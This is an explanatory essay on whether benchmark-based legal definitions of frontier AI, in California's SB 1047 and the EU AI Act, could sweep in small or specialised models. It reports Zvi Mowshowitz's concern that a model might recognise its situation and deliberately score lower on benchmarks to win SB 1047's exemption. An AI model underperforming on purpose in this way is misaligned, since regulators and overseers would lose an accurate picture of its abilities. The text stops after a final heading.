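# Legal definitions of frontier AI that depend on benchmark results, and whether new benchmarks can bring small models under them

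## How a law can define frontier models by their benchmark results

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Laws and bills in Europe and the United States put special duties on the companies that develop them, such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. These laws and bills usually define the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. Some add a benchmark-relative trigger, under which a model is also covered if it matches the results of one or more reference models on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers and companies use to compare AI models.

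The best-known triggers of this kind do not name the benchmarks. New benchmarks appear constantly, and many are narrow, meaning that they test one kind of task and a good score is little evidence of ability at any other. A small model, one trained with far less computation than the leading models, can do very well on a narrow benchmark. Read literally, such a law might count a modest geometry program as a frontier model once somebody publishes a geometry benchmark on which it matches the best models. The question is whether new benchmarks can really bring small models under these laws, and whether an official list of tests would prevent that without exempting dangerous models.

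### Why a law needs a line

Safety duties require money and staff, and a law that imposed them on every AI model would fall mostly on people whose models pose no great risk. Laws usually avoid this kind of problem by setting a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more regulatory scrutiny. For example, US banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer attention from the Federal Reserve, while businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties under labour law. A threshold draws a line at one point on a measurable quantity, although most risks vary continuously and a bank does not suddenly become riskier at $250 billion.

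For AI, the quantity could describe the company (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model, the model's performance, or the model's impact (such as its number of users). Bommasani and colleagues advise against the usual company-level measures because a firm with few employees can build a very influential model. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and add that Anthropic and OpenAI may also look small by such measures. Lawmakers have mostly chosen the resources used to build the model, measured by the number of arithmetic operations in its training.

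A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point; *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives 3.5 × 7.1 as an example. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures a machine's speed.) A compute threshold covers a model if its training used more than a set number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25, or ten trillion trillion. Under *Article 51*, in the AI Act Service Desk's edition, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

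Compute is a practical basis for a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, if only to set a budget, and so knows early whether the law will apply. Benchmark results exist only once there is a model to test. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly require careful handling of training data from a developer who learns only after training that the duty applied. However, outsiders can rerun a benchmark, whereas checking a compute figure may require access to records of the developer's machines.

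### Why drafters add a performance test

Compute thresholds become outdated because training keeps getting more efficient. A level of ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach this year will take fewer next year, and eventually a model below the threshold will be able to do what a model above it could do when the legislature passed the law.

Most estimates suggest that the compute needed to reach a given ability is falling fast, but the rate is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then separates the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same recipe at different scales, ability rose on average by 0.168 units for each unit of increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among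 the leading models, ability rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained. The yearly saving is therefore a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, so the same ability takes roughly a sixth of the compute it took the year before. The three Llama families gave very different results, though, and the full range runs from no saving to a factor of 50.

Other estimates fall in or near that range. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the model that had reached each level of ability with the least compute to date, and estimated a factor of 60. At a factor of 6, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25, the European threshold, in about fifteen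 months. The same fall would take a little over three years at a factor of 2, and about seven months at 50.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores substantially higher than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, though Epoch AI estimates that the two took the same amount of compute to train. Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, can reduce training compute further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

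A legislature can respond by lowering the compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that this would be necessary as training improves, and that compute thresholds would probably fail altogether if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The AI Act gives the European Commission power to amend its thresholds for this reason. But a lower threshold also covers old or badly trained models that used a lot of compute without becoming very capable. A performance test measures ability directly. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, treats training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of what a model can do.

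Such a test uses a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a physical mark from which surveyors measured heights. In AI, a benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers as a single number. The tasks should be separate from the model's training data. MMLU, for instance, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns about 25%.

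### The two parts of the trigger that can move

The standard "as good as the most advanced models on benchmarks" has two parts, and a drafter can fix each one or leave it open.

One part of such a definition is the reference, the model or group of models whose performance sets the bar. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 used a fixed reference, the performance that more than 10^26 operations of training would have achieved "in 2024". The AI Act instead defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the bar rises whenever somebody releases a better one. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) calls the frontier under this approach "a moving capability boundary".

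The other part is the list of tests. SB 1047 referred to benchmarks "commonly used" to measure the general performance of leading models, and Article 51 refers to "indicators and benchmarks"; neither provision names one. A text could instead name its benchmarks. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, put forward a scheme of that sort for applying the European definition. The four combinations look like this:

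| | Open list of benchmarks | Named list of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | SB 1047, April 2024 version | No known example |
| Moving reference | EU AI Act, high-impact capabilities | Proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues |

The empty cell would hold a rule such as "a frontier model is one that scores at least as high on MMLU as GPT-4 did in March 2023". This rule would be easy to apply but would soon be out of date.

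Small models are more likely to be covered by a fixed threshold than by one that moves with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks the leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score built with the same method as Ho and colleagues' scale, and finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a threshold fixed at one year's frontier is about 14 points below the best models a year later, and smaller and smaller models pass it over time. A moving threshold stays near the top score, so a small model remains covered only if it keeps pace with the leaders.

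A moving reference poses its own difficulty because "the most advanced model" may be a different model on each test. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the overall index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. If the bar on each benchmark is the best result so far, the reference is a composite that no actual model matches.

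An open list of benchmarks also changes over time, and AI companies cause much of the change. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how the main comparisons between models have shifted from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where each developer highlights the benchmarks it chooses. If a law relies on a phrase like "commonly used", those choices could determine which benchmarks count under it.

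### Three ways to count a match

A model will usually match the reference model on some of the listed benchmarks and fall short on others, so the law also needs a matching rule. An any-benchmark rule covers a model that matches the reference model on at least one benchmark. An every-benchmark rule covers a model only if it matches the reference model on all of them. An aggregate rule covers a model if its combined score on several benchmarks reaches the reference model's.

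Neither SB 1047's trigger nor Article 51 states which of these applies. Both use the plural "benchmarks" and leave the counting to whoever applies the text. The worry about small models is strongest under the any-benchmark rule, since each new test can only add to a model's chances to match. An aggregate rule is practicable, at least in that combined scores already exist. Epoch AI publishes its index for this kind of comparison, including between models from periods so far apart that single tests no longer separate them.

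### Four ways a small model can match a large one

A match on a benchmark is a fact about two numbers, and quite different things can produce it.

The small model may be as capable as the large one in general, which happens regularly as methods improve. On the combined scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024, scores 1.66, slightly above the 1.60 of the original GPT-4 from March 2023. A benchmark-relative trigger is meant to cover models like this, which have the ability that worried the legislature but could fall below a compute threshold.

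A specialised model, trained on only one kind of task, may equal a much larger general model on that task but on no others. *Data-Centric AI Governance* uses image-recognition models to argue that small models with modest training data can set the frontier of a capability. Large models also specialise, though less. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

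Or the developer may have trained the model on material close to the test. Anson Ho uses the slang term "bench maxxed" for models whose good benchmark results do not carry over to real use. The line between this and specialisation is blurry, but a fresh set of questions of the same kind helps to tell them apart, because a real specialist should still do well on them, unlike a model that has mostly learned the test. The problem also affects the efficiency estimates above, which rest on benchmark scores too. Ho thinks it should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent.

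Finally, the test may be too easy. Most benchmarks become saturated within years or even months, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its stronger successor o3, for example, would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding. A small model that also scores near the maximum would count as matching them. A careless rule could even produce ties at the bottom. Ho and colleagues note that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. If the reference model also scored zero on a new, very hard test, every model would match it.

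These laws target only general ability. A trigger that does not distinguish it from the other three will cover models that nobody meant to cover.

### Two kinds of error

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, calls the two possible mistakes "false positives" and "false negatives". For a legal trigger, a false positive is a harmless model that the law covers anyway. This burdens the developer, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a small startup without the capacity for even a light audit might give up on launching its product. A false negative is a dangerous model that the law misses, which leaves the public exposed to harm.

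An any-benchmark rule misses few capable models but may cover a great many harmless ones. An every-benchmark rule avoids covering the harmless ones, but it also exempts a very powerful model that is weak in just one subject, which gives a developer who wants to escape the law a reason to leave that weakness in place. An aggregate rule falls somewhere between the two, depending on which benchmarks go into the score.

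Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance on a broad suite of general benchmarks, but they concede that a system trained on certain kinds of data might score poorly on that suite and still have dangerous abilities in one area. A model that is good only at designing pathogens would be an example. They suggest keeping the general definition and adding separate triggers for specific dangers, so that a test of general ability does not also have to catch narrow threats. They would also consider letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would reduce the harm from false positives but would not help with models that the trigger missed.

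## The benchmark clause in California's SB 1047 and why it was removed

For its first four months, SB 1047 had a benchmark-relative trigger, which covered some models because of their expected benchmark results, but the bill did not list any benchmarks. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, from the one Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 to the one sent to the governor in September. Only the first six contained this trigger. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a detailed safety protocol, unless the developer could claim an exemption that also depended on benchmarks.

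### The February wording

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered a model that met either of two criteria. The first was that its training used more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or that it could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance on benchmarks commonly used" to measure leading models, "as determined by industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations". The second was that it fell below the threshold "on a specific benchmark" but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

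ITIF, a technology think tank that opposed the bill, noted in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that a model had to meet only one of the criteria, so either its compute or its performance could bring it under the bill. This does not settle how many benchmarks a model had to match to meet the performance criterion.

The second criterion would have prevented the developer of a very capable model from arguing that the bill did not apply because the model did badly on one test. It is also the best evidence of how the drafters meant the first criterion to work. If matching the reference on any one benchmark had been enough to meet the first criterion, a model that fell short on one benchmark but did as well as the reference on the others would already have met it, and the second criterion would have been almost redundant. Courts usually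 avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. The February text therefore makes more sense if the first criterion called for an overall judgment of ability, or for a match on every benchmark with the second criterion as an exception, than if a match on any one benchmark was enough.

The words "in 2024" caused a separate problem because, read literally, they limited the compute threshold to models trained that year. A model trained with ten times as much compute in 2025 would have been covered only through its performance. The words were still in the bill in March. According to a footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the drafters had meant to remove them earlier, and Wiener had agreed to do so.

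### The spring wording

The amendments of 20 March rewrote the performance test. The 16 April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model trained with compute "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected" to perform similarly to, or better than, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The relevant benchmarks were those "commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models. The Senate committee quoted the same clause from the March version, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes it from the version the Senate passed in May, so the wording did not change in that period.

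The new word "general" makes it harder to argue that any benchmark counts, since one geometry test does not measure general performance. But the drafters had deleted the second criterion, which had been stronger evidence against that reading.

The mention of compute matters more, because the spring text started from how much compute the developer had used and what one could expect that much compute to produce. This works like a compute threshold that falls as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance falls sixfold each year, the estimate derived from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 2.8 × 10^24 in 2026. If it halves each year, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and then 2.5 × 10^25. A geometry program trained with 10^21 operations is far below all of these figures. A new geometry benchmark on which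 it beat the best models would change neither its compute nor what one could expect that much compute to achieve in general.

A harder case is a model that performs much better than its training compute suggests, for example because its developer distilled it from a larger one. The clause could mean that the amount of compute alone must justify the expectation, or that the training method counts too. If only compute counted, many distilled models would have escaped the clause, even though they are among the small models that a performance test is supposed to find.

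Nobody could look up the score that a model had to reach. Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest models so far had probably been trained with only about 10^25 operations, about a tenth of the reference model's compute, so a developer would have had to extrapolate the reference model's results. The text also did not define "similar".

The committee found "a lack of clarity" in the definition and asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used. The February text had given standard-setting organisations a part in this decision, but the spring text no longer mentioned them. Wiener promised to work on clarifying which models the bill would cover.

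No court interpreted the clause, because the bill did not become law. A judge would probably have consulted the committee's analysis, which describes the clause's goal as continuing to cover models "powerful enough to cause critical harms" as the appropriate thresholds changed. Judging a model's overall ability fits that goal better than looking for a match on any single benchmark. But neither the goal nor the clause's wording provides a method for combining conflicting results.

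### The exemption and its "all benchmarks" condition

New benchmarks affected the bill's exemption more directly. The February text called this exemption a "positive safety determination", and the April text called it a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it before training if the planned model would have "lower performance on all benchmarks relevant" to the definition of a covered model than either a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had the exemption. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone create a weapon that causes mass casualties, or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

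The exemption was useful mainly for models that were trained with a lot of compute but were not very capable, and for models that had fallen behind others already found to be safe.

To claim the exemption, the developer had to expect the new model to score lower than the comparison model on every relevant benchmark. A new benchmark adds a condition without removing any, so it can narrow the exemption but never widen it. For example, a covered model might score below a harmless comparison model on five tests, but above it on a geometry benchmark that later comes into common use. The developer could then no longer use that comparison, although the model is no more dangerous than before.

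A tie, whether at zero or at the maximum, would have had the same effect because it is not a lower score. How often new benchmarks would defeat a claim depends on how closely results on different benchmarks agree.

Developers had some protection. They could choose the comparison model, so each newly exempt model gave them another option, and only benchmarks commonly used to measure general performance counted. A developer who could not claim the exemption before training could test the finished model and try again. Most importantly, a new benchmark could make an already covered model ineligible for the exemption, but the "all benchmarks" condition could not bring any other model under the bill.

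The California Legislature's April text added a requirement that the model not have "greater general capability" than the comparison model. This made the exemption harder to claim, because a developer had to meet the new condition as well as the one about every benchmark. The addition also suggests that the drafters did not equate benchmark scores with general capability.

Some readers thought the exemption was too easy to get. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, a blog post about the February text, worried that a developer might make its model do badly on the benchmarks, for instance by leaving relevant data out of training. If an earlier developer had inflated its scores by training for the tests, a later one could score lower just by not doing so. He also thought that a model might recognise its situation and deliberately score lower, that it might turn out better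 than its developer had predicted, and that the benchmarks might be bad at measuring what people care about. A dangerous model could therefore get the exemption if its abilities did not show up in its scores, while a harmless specialist model could be denied it.

### Whether the clause would have covered startups

Wiener presented the bill as applying only to the largest models and not to startups. Dean Ball, an early critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that it applied to all models that reached the same performance, "regardless of the compute budget required to make them", and therefore to startups as well as large corporations.

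Rough cost estimates illustrate Ball's point. In a later post, *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, training a model with the same ability three years later would cost between about $320,000 and $510,000. If the compute only halves each year, it would still cost only $9 million to $14 million. Cheaper chips would lower these figures further. Because the threshold stayed at 2024 performance, many startups could eventually have reached it.

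They would have reached it by building generally capable models, though, and Mowshowitz did not regard that as a fault. He liked the clause because it extended the bill to models as good as the best ones, regardless of how much compute they used. In his view the test concerned general capability, "not hitting specific benchmarks". He thought at most three existing models might qualify, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude, and he was unsure about Claude. No open-weight model came close. He suggested that developers whose open models looked as good as GPT-4 because of gamed benchmarks could stop gaming them, or point out that users still preferred GPT-4.

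User preference would be sensible evidence in such a dispute, but the clause did not mention it, and a developer could not have counted on the state's lawyers accepting it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who supported the bill, wanted it to use compute alone, because developers can game benchmarks and the bill did not specify which ones counted. A compute-only test would have made coverage much easier to predict, but it would have missed capable models trained with little compute, which the clause was meant to catch.

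Even the bill's supporters disagreed about how high the bar was. Mowshowitz thought a model qualified if it was as good as the best models of the day. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (20 May 2024), Wiener assured open-source developers that the requirements applied only to a model "more powerful than any closed source or open sourced model" then in existence. The spring text supports Wiener's reading, since nobody had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations. Mowshowitz was reading the February text, where the comparison was less clear. Still, the two readings differ by about a factor of ten in compute, and a small developer could hardly have been confident which one the state would adopt.

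Whether the bill should have covered a startup's model in 2027 depends on how dangerous 2024-level performance turned out to be. If it was harmless, the exemption was meant to help, and Mowshowitz later wrote that it had done "an excellent job" of handling false positives. That claim is convincing for a model weaker than an exempt one at everything. It is less convincing for a startup that specialises, because a model unusually good at one commonly tested subject could fail the "all benchmarks" condition there.

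A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce also objected to the definition. It told the Senate committee that smaller or weaker models could present much greater risks than large ones, so the bill was both too broad and too narrow. A benchmark of general performance does not answer this objection, because it would miss a model that is dangerous in only one field.

### Predicting results before training

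People can only obey a law if they can find out whether it applies to them. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to give fair notice of what it requires, although they tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that when a definition is uncertain, some companies comply unnecessarily, while others break the law unintentionally and are punished for it.

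SB 1047 made this problem worse because its duties began before training. A developer planning a training run knows roughly how much compute it will use. To apply the spring clause, it also had to forecast how its own model and a hypothetical 2024 model would score on a set of tests that nobody had listed. Training a large model takes months, during which new benchmarks can appear and old ones fall out of use, and the clause did not say when a benchmark had to be "commonly used". The words "could reasonably be expected" suggest that a developer should be judged by what it could have known when it made the decision. If so, a benchmark published later would not count against it, but without a date in the text, developers could not be certain of this.

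The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Wiener's explanation of the compute threshold. He said that the average performance of models is predictably related to their training compute, and that performance on any individual task also tends to rise with compute, "but with less predictability". A developer could therefore reasonably forecast a combined score before training, which is roughly what an overall judgment of general performance would have required. The exemption instead required a separate forecast for each benchmark, and one wrong forecast was enough to defeat a developer's claim to it. Mowshowitz, who generally supported the bill, also asked how a developer could know its scores in advance.

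The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition of a covered model meant in practice. It also called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer had to determine whether a model was safe before training it, but needed to train it to find out. The Senate committee rejected the second complaint, pointing out that the bill only required a developer to determine *whether* it could establish the model's safety in advance. Most developers probably could not, but they could still train the model once they had put the required protections in place.

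This is a good answer to the claim that the bill banned training, but it is less useful to the developer of a small model who does not know whether the bill applies and must decide whether to pay for the protections. The bill forgave good-faith mistakes about the exemption if the developer reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. But a developer who had wrongly concluded that its model was not covered would have had to argue that its expectation had been reasonable.

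Wiener wrote in his open letter that no one benefits from rules that are "vague and impossible to know in advance". He was comparing the bill's safety duties with ordinary liability law, under which anyone can already sue a developer for harm, and he had a fair case that the bill was more specific. But the benchmark clause was not specific enough to meet his own standard. Democrats on the U.S. House Science Committee had a broader concern. In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, they described the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to implement the bill as "significantly underdeveloped".

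### Why Wiener took the clause out

In the open letter, Wiener acknowledged good-faith concerns that the wording could burden smaller developers and academic researchers, and said he was considering changes to the definition of a covered model. Soon afterwards, he announced at a town hall that a covered model would have to cost at least $100 million to train as well as use 10^26 operations, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He explained that the bill was not meant for people who build smaller models.

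The amendment of 5 June made this change and deleted the performance clause. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a newsletter on state legislation, links the deletion to a fear that the bill would over time catch smaller models, which it describes as having similar general capability but doing worse on any given benchmark. This is nearly the reverse of the worry about narrow tests, which is that a model does well on one benchmark but lacks the general capability. MultiState's description also resembles the second criterion of the February text, which was gone by the spring. MultiState also quotes Wiener's reason, which was to focus on "well-resourced developers" while leaving startups "free to innovate without any new burdens".

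None of these statements mentions new benchmarks or small models that excel at a single task. According to the public record, Wiener wanted to assure startups that the bill did not apply to them, and the performance clause made that hard to say simply. The record contains no evidence that he or his staff thought a narrow benchmark could trigger coverage.

Under the old definition, the performance clause was an alternative to the compute threshold, so it could bring models below that threshold under the bill. The new definition instead added a cost condition that models had to meet as well as the compute threshold, which could only reduce the number of models covered. *Legal Considerations* describes the performance clause as a safeguard against covering too little as methods improved, and the cost condition as a safeguard against covering too much as compute became cheaper.

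Mowshowitz thought the change made no immediate difference, because 10^26 operations still cost more than $100 million at the time. He expected the price to drop below that within the year, after which the cost condition would determine which models were covered. If the price of compute then halved, $100 million would buy twice as many operations and the effective threshold would double. Models below the threshold would also become more capable for the same compute. He concluded that the law, which had "previously strengthened over time," would now weaken further.

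The June amendments removed benchmarks from subdivision (f), the part of the bill that defined a covered model, but the exemption still required lower performance on all benchmarks relevant under that subdivision. The marked-up text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June, shows this mismatch. A developer could have argued that the condition was satisfied automatically, or that nobody could satisfy it.

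The committee proposed removing the exemption. It found the requirement that developers assess a model "before it exists" confusing, and quoted the same catch-22 complaint that the Senate committee had rejected in April. It also thought it made little sense for the bill to treat models above a compute threshold as inherently risky and then fully exempt some of them.

The Assembly committee recognized that a fixed compute threshold would go out of date. It thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause serious harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. It therefore let a state agency change the number of operations by regulation from 2027. The agency would have done part of what the performance clause had done automatically, and developers would always have known the current number. But the agency could not change the $100 million condition,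 so a very capable model that cost less than that to train would have stayed outside the bill however low the agency set the compute threshold.

The final version kept this arrangement. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate passed it the next day, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

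The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the veto highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered. Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The performance clause would have covered few specialised models, since it was based on general performance. It would have covered small models with broad abilities, but Wiener had removed it to reassure small-model developers.

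## Definitions that follow the most advanced models, in the EU AI Act and in industry

Unlike SB 1047, the EU's AI Act is in force, and its standard rises as the best models improve. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name.

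The Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Providers of any such model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model also poses "systemic risk", they must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A small model therefore comes under the heavier duties only if it is general-purpose and counts as comparable to the most advanced models.

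### What "high-impact capabilities" means

Article 3(64) sets the threshold at the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. The word "recorded" suggests measured results, such as benchmark scores. The article does not specify how many models count as the most advanced and, like Article 51, leaves open how to decide whether another model matches them.

According to *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, benchmarks for assessing high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality", so a geometry test would be a poor choice. European courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding on their own.

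The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) go further, equating having high-impact capabilities with being "amongst the 'most advanced models'". That phrase describes a whole model and would be odd for one that leads on a single test and is mediocre elsewhere. The Commission's reading is therefore closer to an aggregate rule than to an any-benchmark rule, though the guidelines give no formula for combining results. The Commission also expects the required level to change as capabilities increase. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

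### Two routes to the heavier duties

One route is the compute threshold. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will, and the provider may learn this before training starts.

The European Commission can also designate a model by deciding that it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as the provision for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold.

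This leaves the awkward case of a model below the 10^25 compute threshold that matches the leading models on benchmarks but that nobody has designated. Read literally, Article 51 already covers it, because having high-impact capabilities is enough and the compute figure only creates a presumption. The European Commission agrees that a model belongs to the class from the moment it meets the condition. But in its view, providers must currently notify the Commission only if their model crosses the compute threshold or if they use enough additional compute to modify a model that has high-impact capabilities. Benchmark results could become another reason only if the Commission adopted a delegated act, which is secondary legislation made under powers in the main law.

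In practice, a small developer whose model does well on a new benchmark does not have to report it. A cautious lawyer might still worry, because a court could read the text literally and find that the heavier duties had applied all along.

### How a provider can object

A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, usually because it is not among the most advanced. The European Commission expects benchmark results as part of the evidence. If the model is unfinished, the provider can submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use.

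The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This is likely to be harder the further the model's compute exceeds 10^25, since the Commission takes the excess into account. Safety measures do not help the provider's case, because a model with safeguards still has risks to manage. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

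The provider of a large model could use new benchmarks to argue that the model is not advanced, by looking for tests on which it scores below the leading models and presenting those results as evidence. The Commission has some protection against this because it will also consider any other evidence about the model's capabilities.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

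Such reasons may not be hard to find, because the standard moves. At its recent pace, the top score on Epoch AI's combined index rises by about 7 points in six months, more than three times the gap between the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models in September 2026. A model that was just good enough for designation could be well behind the frontier by the time its provider can first object. A new benchmark on which the model did badly might also count as a new reason. But the provider would have to comply in the meantime, which could be expensive for a startup.

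### Whether the Commission could designate a small specialist

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider before designating a model. The text in Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* has seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training, or a substitute such as its cost
- the types of input and output
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities
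- its impact on the EU market through its reach
- the number of registered end-users

The criterion about inputs and outputs suggests narrow comparisons, because it refers to "state of the art thresholds" for "each modality", meaning each type of material, such as text or images. The Commission could therefore compare an image generator with other image generators, even if the first is far less capable overall than a leading language model. The annex also gives "biological sequences" as an example of a specific type of input or output, which suggests that its drafters were thinking about more than general conversation and reasoning.

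Most of the other criteria make a small model less likely to qualify, because its parameter count, data and compute all tend to be low. The benchmark criterion itself also includes the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, its ability to learn new ones and its autonomy. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so one excellent geometry score would have to outweigh a lot of contrary evidence.

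Reach is a bigger risk for a small developer. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A cheap model that does a few office tasks well could meet this threshold without being near the frontier on any benchmark. Article 51 allows designation for impact as well as capabilities, but reach is only one criterion, so the model would not necessarily be designated.

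This applies only if the model is general-purpose. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. The European Commission decided that it could not feasibly list the tasks, so it normally considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold for systemic risk is 100 times as high.

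This criterion is only indicative, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. In its example, a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech meets the criterion, with ten times the required compute, but is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same applies to models that only increase the resolution of images. Models for chess or weather do not meet the criterion about outputs.

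A model that reads and writes only DNA sequences would almost certainly fall outside the definition too, no matter how well it performed. The reference to biological sequences therefore seems to matter mainly for general-purpose models that can also handle them. Excluding specialized models protects the harmless ones, but the exclusion also applies to dangerous ones.

Image generators are the hardest case. The Commission considers them narrower than language models but accepts that they can be general-purpose. If an image generator trained with less than 10^25 operations led its field, the Commission could designate it after comparing it only with other image generators. That comparison would still be much broader than a single benchmark, because making images covers many different tasks.

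The Commission may also use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose, according to a footnote in the guidelines. New tests could then affect coverage in a second way, although narrow tests would be useless for this purpose.

### A geometry model as an example

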